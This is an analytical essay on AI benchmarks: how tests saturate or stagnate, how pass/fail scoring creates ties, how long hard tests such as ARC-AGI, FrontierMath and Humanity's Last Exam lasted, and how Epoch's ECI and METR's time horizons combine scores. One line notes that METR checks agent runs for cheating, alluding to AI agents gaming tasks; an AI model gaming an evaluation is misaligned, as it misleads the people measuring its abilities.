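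*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plots the index against each test's best score, which helps to separate saturated tests that models have nearly solved from those they haven't. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. Natural Questions and QuAC, which test question answering, had high indices with top scores well below 100%, as did most of the seven writing tests.

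Majumdar explains the low-scoring ties by arguing that some tasks have a true ceiling below 100%. Which short story is best, for example, depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't specify, so no model can reliably write the best one. If this is right, some of the ties are real saturation. But the standard-error formula is designed for scores such as the share of correct answers, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' ratings need their own error estimates. Noisy ratings could produce a similar cluster of scores on a writing test where models still have room to improve.

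The distinction matters because a stagnated test can become useful again. The slides cite the first version of ARC-AGI, on which models were tied until a breakthrough in how developers built them. A saturated test can't recover this way because it leaves little room for a better model to stand out.

Other researchers define or measure these properties differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, defines saturation as a decline in a benchmark's ability to separate models, which often but not always occurs when scores are near the maximum. LiveBench would count as saturated under that definition. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores 158 benchmarks separately on how well they distinguish between models and how well they resist saturation.

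Ties also depend on which models are compared. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed published results for the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the 134 entries solved and others failed 94% of the problems. But the ten best entries all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their ranking. Among the top thirty entries, none of the 29 pairs with adjacent ranks differed by more than chance would explain. On a larger test from the same family, with 2,294 problems and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed by more than chance would explain.

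The tie at the top of SWE-bench Verified looks more like stagnation than saturation. The best agents each solve 79% of the problems, but the top ten together solve about 90%, so other leading agents solve about half of the problems that a top-scoring agent fails. Human estimates of difficulty also suggest that the 51 unsolved problems are mostly hard rather than broken. Before any of these agents existed, annotators estimated that 33% of those problems would take more than an hour and only 14% would take less than 15 minutes. For the 285 problems that all ten agents solved, they estimated that 49% would take less than 15 minutes.

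### How pass/fail scoring creates ties

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that much apparent saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. Most agent benchmarks score each attempt only as a pass or a fail. The paper re-scores published results from eight benchmarks and concludes that pass/fail scoring hides differences between models in two ways.

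Some benchmark tests accept incorrect solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that the original tests accepted, while agents next to each other on the leaderboard typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Under the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents are statistically tied with the leader. The stricter tests reduce that group to five, but adjacent agents remain tied, so correcting the tests restores only part of the ranking.

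Pass/fail scoring also doesn't record how far a result exceeds the pass mark. In one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a limit and then discards it. An agent that makes the query ten times faster than necessary gets the same score as one that barely meets the limit.

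Dong and colleagues propose a graded score that keeps this information:

$$s = G \times \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

*J* is the measured result, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the result of a human or expert reference solution. *G* is 1 if the work passes a validity check and 0 otherwise, so a fast program that gives wrong answers gets no credit.

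Suppose an expert makes a program twice as fast as the original. An agent that also doubles its speed scores 1, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3, the maximum. If the expert's result were the pass mark, all three agents would pass, and an agent that made the program 1.4 times as fast would fail. Under the graded rule, that agent scores about 0.5.

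The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling and stops a few tasks from dominating the total. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, one problem's scores span four orders of magnitude. If the score used plain differences, 5% of the problems would account for 79% of the total, compared with 11% for the logarithmic version. The score is capped at 3 because the formula would otherwise turn small gains into huge scores on tasks where the expert barely beat the baseline.

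ALE-Bench also provides the clearest evidence for graded scoring. When Dong and colleagues set the pass mark at the median human contestant's result, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier, meaning the test could not separate any of them from the leader. The graded score split the same ten models into three tiers.

Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level was less effective. It separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. The experiment did not add new tasks, as a new version of a benchmark normally would.

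Results for the other benchmarks are mixed. In the table, *S* is a version of the saturation index that compares models task by task.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten, pass/fail | Tiers in the top ten, graded | *S*, pass/fail | *S*, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | programming contests | 47.8% | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| AlgoTune | faster numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
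| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | faster real-world software | 36.3% | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| MLE-bench | data-science competitions | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

With graded scoring, only ALE-Bench changes from saturated to clearly unsaturated. AlgoTune improves slightly, and SWE-fficiency needed little improvement. On MLE-bench, a few extreme results add noise, and the leaders become harder to separate.

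How a benchmark combines its graded results also affects how many tiers of models it separates. SWE-fficiency's official score is already graded, but it uses a type of average in which failed tasks dominate. That score puts all seven models in one tier, while simple pass/fail scoring separates them into four.

The broad claim about saturation goes further than the evidence. ALE-Bench officially uses graded scores, and Dong and colleagues created the pass/fail version for comparison. Their experiment shows that pass/fail scoring can make different models look tied, but not how many existing ties arise this way. In many agent tests, pass/fail scoring doesn't discard any measurement that could be recovered. Dong and colleagues found such a measurement in 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, but in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

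Where it is possible to measure how well a model completed a task, the results can show large differences that pass/fail scores miss. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times each on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scores. All three passed every attempt at one task, which required speeding up a portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, while the other two managed about 1.3 times. The overall ranking changed much less. Graded scoring separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail scoring, and the additional difference disappeared when the researchers counted only passing attempts.

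### When saturation is good news

Saturation of a valid test is good news because the task can count as solved. The leading models may also perform the task more consistently. Akhtar and colleagues cite parallel research in which results became much less sensitive to small changes in the experiment as tests saturated.

Saturated tests are often flawed. Forty of the 60 benchmarks in the study had documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination (test questions appearing in models' training data). These 40 were saturated more often than the rest, but they were also older. The study also documents contamination in Math-500, which otherwise seems a good candidate for a solved test because it has near-perfect scores and an exact answer to each problem. According to the slides, saturation on a test with known validity problems is the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that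 a question about AI's abilities is settled.

A tie can also be enough for a practical decision. A company that only needs solutions as good as the median ALE-Bench contestant's can choose among at least five models based on price. The savings may be large, because Dong and colleagues found median costs from $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt among agents tied in the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A company that wants the best possible solution would still need the graded scores.

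## How long tests built to be hard have lasted

Akhtar and colleagues counted how many benchmarks had saturated by one date, but we need a launch date and a run of scores to work out how long each one lasted. The table gives both for six benchmarks that researchers designed to be hard for the AI systems of the time.

| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | Latest score | Months between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
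| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% (September 2026) | about 75 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 97.6%, on its hardest problems (September 2026) | 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 65.0%, with tools (September 2026) | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |
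| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 100%, or 81.2% on the standard harness (November 2026) | 8 |

Four of the six tests have little or no room left for higher scores. On three of those four, scores rose from almost zero to above 95% in under two years.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as objects and basic geometry, so factual knowledge doesn't help. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help either.

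The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Similar programs dominated for three more years. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model during the test itself. OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models that reasoned at length before answering, came next. The cost per puzzle fell from $4,500 for o3 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By September 2026, all five models with ARC-AGI-1 results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored between 97.5% and 98.5%.

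ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used rules with several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The best contest entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 95.8% in the table is an ARC Prize figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

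That is well above what a typical person manages. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that at least two human testers solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. On average, about 75% of people solve a given puzzle.

The rise came partly from better reasoning and partly from systems that some developers built specifically for the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, fixed its errors and combined several independent attempts.

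Developers may also have trained models on imitation puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few kinds of puzzle would still be new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, and cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that those puzzles explain the score, because ARC's example puzzles are public and a model could pick up the code from them.

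The 2026 contest results give mixed evidence. The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics cards and no internet access. Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than a single decisive trick. But Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%. It beat the previous year's winner, though on a different set of puzzles. A model that small has very little general ability, so specialised effort must be enough to solve at least part of ARC-AGI-2.

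### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To keep scores from random play near zero, the developers ran up to a million random moves and checked that these never completed a level beyond the first.

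The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking between actions doesn't count. Each level's score is a human reference count of actions divided by the model's count, then squared. A model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as the reference would score 1%.

The launch comparison used different scales for people, who could solve 100% of the games, and AI, which scored below 1%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the scale used for AI. By that estimate, the gap at launch was still large, but about half the size it appeared to be.

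OpenAI also found that much of its models' trouble came from the harness. After every action, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

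The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, now reports both kinds of score. Its "provider adapter" lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort on the standard harness, it scored 62.7% and cost more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from this that the software mattered more than the reasoning setting. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness, on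 which Astra scored 62.7%.

The headline overstates the result, though. With the same two memory settings in OpenAI's experiment, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on public games, where it had done better than on the hidden ones. Good memory added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's, so the rest of the difference between them has to come from the models. A harness can also greatly raise a weaker model's score. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

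The adapted score is the better guide to headroom. Human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so the standard harness, which deletes a model's reasoning, adds a handicap that people didn't have. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and expects a future system with human-level general intelligence to cope with it. The ranking on that harness is different, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leading at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who cares only about the standard harness could reasonably say that ARC-AGI-3 still has headroom.

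### Mathematics, expert questions and paid work

Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) introduced *FrontierMath*, a set of original, unpublished problems written by research mathematicians. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and each has an answer a program can check. The best models solved under 2%. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. The 2024 figure also covers easier problems, so the table probably understates the progress.

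Checkable answers help explain the speed. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can master any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics with numerical answers fits that description about as well as any field.

The Tier 4 scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The values OpenAI lists for several models fit a test of only 41 problems, where each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points. According to The Next Web, OpenAI changed Claude Fable 5.1's score after publication from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On 41 problems, those scores would be 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

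*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Scores at launch were all under 10%, partly because of this selection. A new model with different weaknesses would score somewhat higher without being better overall.

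Still, that can't account for most of the later rise. Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 points in one year, and OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% in September 2026. The model was allowed to use tools, which accounts for some of the gain. Two other Claude models scored 63.8% and 63.6%, close enough that the differences could be chance. GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.2%, despite its near-perfect results in mathematics. The similar Claude scores could be an early sign of stagnation, or the three models may share the same gaps in knowledge because they come from one company.

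The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects that people did for pay. An agent succeeds only if judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's, so a mostly finished job counts as a failure. At first, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects successfully. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out roughly two months earlier. Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of the projects, but because the score doubled so quickly, I don't expect the test to stay hard for long.

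### Hacking tests and an official deadline

Governments want cybersecurity test results to judge how dangerous a model is. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. In early July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the existing tests, many of them scripted hacking challenges or searches for old bugs, were already too easy for models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

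David Slater co-founded Armadin, which attacks its clients' systems to find weaknesses. He said that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the team considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin has a commercial interest in that opinion, but OpenAI's figures from September 2026 partly support it. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests the same skill.

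OpenAI worried that the models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second ExploitBench from flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score dropped from 100% to 39.0%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure could explain the drop, or the new flaws could be harder to exploit. Either way, an agency that relied on the original version would have overestimated how often Astra can exploit a new flaw and underestimated the difference between the two models.

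### Robots

Household robotics is the usual example of a problem that is still hard for AI. Stanford HAI contrasts robots' 12% success rate on "real household tasks" with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The word "real" may be misleading, because the 12% probably comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, the other robot benchmark in the same chapter, which also runs in simulation. If so, the contrast is mainly between short movements and long household chores, and success in actual homes could be even lower.

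Newer results suggest that robotics scores are rising too. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the Ember-0 robotics benchmark, up from a previous best of 20%. Ember-0 is a different test, so this score doesn't update the 12% figure.

Progress on physical tasks may be slower. Homes are unpredictable, robots differ, and a chore has many acceptable outcomes, so it is hard to score attempts automatically. The opposite conditions helped models with mathematics. But a low score at one date is weak evidence that a test will stay hard, as every early score in the table shows.

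### Why the gains are not comparable

Scores rose by at least 55 points in 20 months on Humanity's Last Exam and by about 39 points in 13 months on the Remote Labor Index. These similar monthly gains don't show that AI is improving at similar speeds in both, because a point measures something different on each test. A point is 25 questions on the exam and one per cent of a set of paid projects on the index. On ARC-AGI-3, a model can also gain points by finishing the same levels in fewer moves.

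How fast scores rise also depends on the spread of difficulty among a test's items. In the formula from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. If every item on one test has difficulty 0 and the items on another are spread evenly from −6 to 6, a model whose ability rises from −3 to 3 goes from 5% to 95% on the first test and from 25% to 75% on the second. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough on the first test and steady progress on the second.

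ARC-AGI-3 may resemble the first test. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to waste many moves even in games they solved. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Scores on a test like that can stay near zero for a long time while models improve, then rise sharply.

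### Famous tests and typical ones

The tests in the table are a poor sample of benchmarks in general. Famous tests attract unusual effort. Faisal counts 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries in the 2026 ARC contests, which offer nearly $1 million in prizes. Only about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from three or more dates. Journalists also have more reason to write about a hard test when an AI system beats it than when none does. Both effects make lifespans look shorter than they typically are.

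Other effects work in the opposite direction. A test that models solve in its first month rarely becomes famous, so the shortest lifespans tend to be left out. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted at least 20 months and the Remote Labor Index at least 13. Both are unfinished, and an average that excluded unfinished tests would count only the ones models solved fastest. Some tests also end for reasons other than saturation, as SWE-bench Verified did when OpenAI stopped reporting it.

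The table probably understates the typical lifespan. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, about 45% of the benchmarks more than five years old were still unsaturated according to the study's index, although some of those may have lasted because few developers were still trying to beat them. For tests on which the leading companies compete, one or two years is more realistic. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3.

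## How different benchmarks are joined on one scale

A composite index combines each model's scores on many tests into one number, which is meant to make progress on different tests comparable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, which outside evaluators have used to estimate how fast the company's models are improving.

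### One curve per test

The ECI adapts item response theory (IRT), which schools can use to compare pupils who sat different exams. IRT estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, on a single scale. The formula that helped find faulty GSM8K questions is the simplest version of IRT. Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each one:

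$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is the slope of benchmark *b*, $D_b$ is its difficulty, and $C_m$ is the capability of model *m* (its ECI). As in the simpler formula, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

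| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the model must be ln 4 / α, or 1.39 / α, points above the benchmark's difficulty. A model scoring 20% is the same distance below. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 2.77 / α points, which is 34.7 for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

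A test with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range, and it saturates sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, links a shallow slope to a wide spread of difficulty among a test's tasks.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose there are two tests, and three models with these scores:

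| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both slopes are 0.1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 120.

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 120.
2. Model B scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 20 points higher, at 140.
3. Model B scores only 27% on the hard test, so that test must be 10 points above it, at 150.
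4. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above the test, at 160.

Model C is therefore 40 points ahead of model A, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the scores for the empty cells. Model A should score about 5% on the hard test, and model C about 98% on the easy one.

The comparison depends entirely on model B. If its developer had trained it on tasks like those in the hard test and it scored 50% there, the hard test would appear to have a difficulty of 140. Model C would then drop from 160 to 150, even though its answers had not changed. Real data contain many models that link the benchmarks, so one odd result distorts the scale less.

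Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each quantity, and reports the average and a 90% interval. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not models' release dates or the computing power used to train them.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

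### Missing scores and shifting values

Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The gaps would matter less if they were random, but developers can choose which results to announce. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' scores may be cherry-picked, and tries to balance them with its own tests and with independent leaderboards that also publish unflattering results.

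Each new batch of scores also changes the estimates for old models. If a new result shows that a test is harder than it seemed, the estimate rises for every model that did well on it. Anyone tracking progress therefore needs to download the whole series again instead of adding the newest value to an old chart.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. IRT avoids this when it is applied to individual questions, but many developers publish only overall scores. To test how much the choice matters, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. In 95% of the runs, the estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The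 trend is therefore fairly robust to removing benchmarks, but it could still change if the pool included kinds of work that none of the current benchmarks cover.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point rise always multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But each 10 points may not add the same amount of useful ability. A company may gain nothing until a model is reliable enough to work without supervision, and then gain a great deal at once.

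A single number also hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photo was taken. A later four-axis version of the index is meant to separate such abilities.

### Why the index still needs unsolved tests

Epoch says that the ECI allows comparisons "even over timespans long enough for single benchmarks to reach saturation". This works well for past models, because an old test can still measure the gap between two old models after newer ones have mastered it. Epoch adds that the index has no maximum, which is true of the formula but less helpful in practice.

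A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts all tests on a common scale. GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and roughly 21% on the Remote Labor Index would count towards the four. Its 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would be too high, so it would need two more scores from Epoch's many other tests. A model that scored above 90% on nearly all of Epoch's tests would have no ECI score.

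The rule exists because scores near the ceiling give little information about capability. Epoch assumes that scores vary less from their expected values near 0% and 100%, but the curve relating capability to expected score flattens even faster there. By a simple approximation, if scores on a test with ARC-AGI's slope typically miss their expected value by 10 percentage points in the middle of the range, a score of 50% locates a model to within about 1.9 ECI points. The uncertainty rises to 3.2 points at 90% and 9.6 points at 99%. It would take about 25 scores of 99% to match the precision of one score of 50%.

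The rule also doesn't detect stagnation. The tied leaders on LiveBench, one of the tests Ho and colleagues used, score well below the 90% limit, so LiveBench would count as informative for all of them even though it does little to separate them. Faulty questions cause a related problem. If they prevent even a perfect solver from scoring above 88%, the formula can't register any improvement beyond that score.

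Adding harder tests helps, but the difficulty of new tests is the least certain. When every model scores close to zero, the data can show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The ECI can connect a series of tests that each stay useful for a year or two, but people have to keep building new ones.

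### Forecasts, cheaper training and sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the long series of capability estimates in three ways. Their paper's scale differs from that of the current ECI. Zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 to 16 points a year on the current scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the anchor. Extending the trend by three years gave a forecast of about 4.4 units in October 2028. The researchers estimated that a model with that score would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans more than a factor of ten,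 and it assumes that the trend stays linear, which it may not. A forecast made by the same method in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, probably because developers were about to release the first reasoning models.

Next, the researchers estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. They assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

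where *F* is the amount of computation used in training, *k* is the benefit of using more of it, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with computing power alone would require multiplying it by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. In other words, the computation needed to reach a fixed capability fell about sixfold each year.

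The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It relies on three families of four Meta models each. One family implied a twentyfold gain, while the other two implied fourfold and fivefold gains. The full range was from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. Another method, which looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation, gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold. The evidence supports the conclusion that training has become much more efficient, but it hardly narrows down how much.

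Finally, Ho and colleagues used their method to detect sudden accelerations in progress. They simulated ten years of models and test scores in which progress doubled in speed at a known date. The method usually detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations without an acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of ten and the method detected every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend using it alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

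In the real data, the method detected a speed-up in progress in April 2024 by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold. Later work by Epoch AI also found an acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. The two results share much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

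### A plain average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a simpler index, which is a weighted average of each model's scores on a chosen set of tests. Anyone can see how a result is calculated, and a model's score doesn't change when other models are added. When tests saturate, the company replaces them and releases a new version of the index.

Each new version changes the tests, which breaks the trend. Suppose a model scores 95%, 90% and 40% on three equally weighted tests, for an average of 75%. If the company replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 20%, the average falls to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from different versions are comparable only if someone runs the old models on the new tests. The ECI needs fewer reruns because it estimates how difficult the new test is.

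An average also counts a rise from 40% to 50% on a test the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the first gain corresponds to about 2 ECI points and the second to nearly 6, because the second cuts the model's errors by two-thirds. The ECI's weighting makes more sense if the remaining questions are hard but fair. If many of them are faulty, a plain average is safer because it gives less weight to gains near the top of the scale.

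### Measuring models by the length of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

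METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, although it relies on estimates for some tasks. It then runs each AI agent six times per task, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

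$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon.

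This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. Since a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people, a new model's results don't change the scale for older models.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would probably be faster, so the same tasks would count as shorter.

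How long a task takes people isn't always a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would appear to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down.

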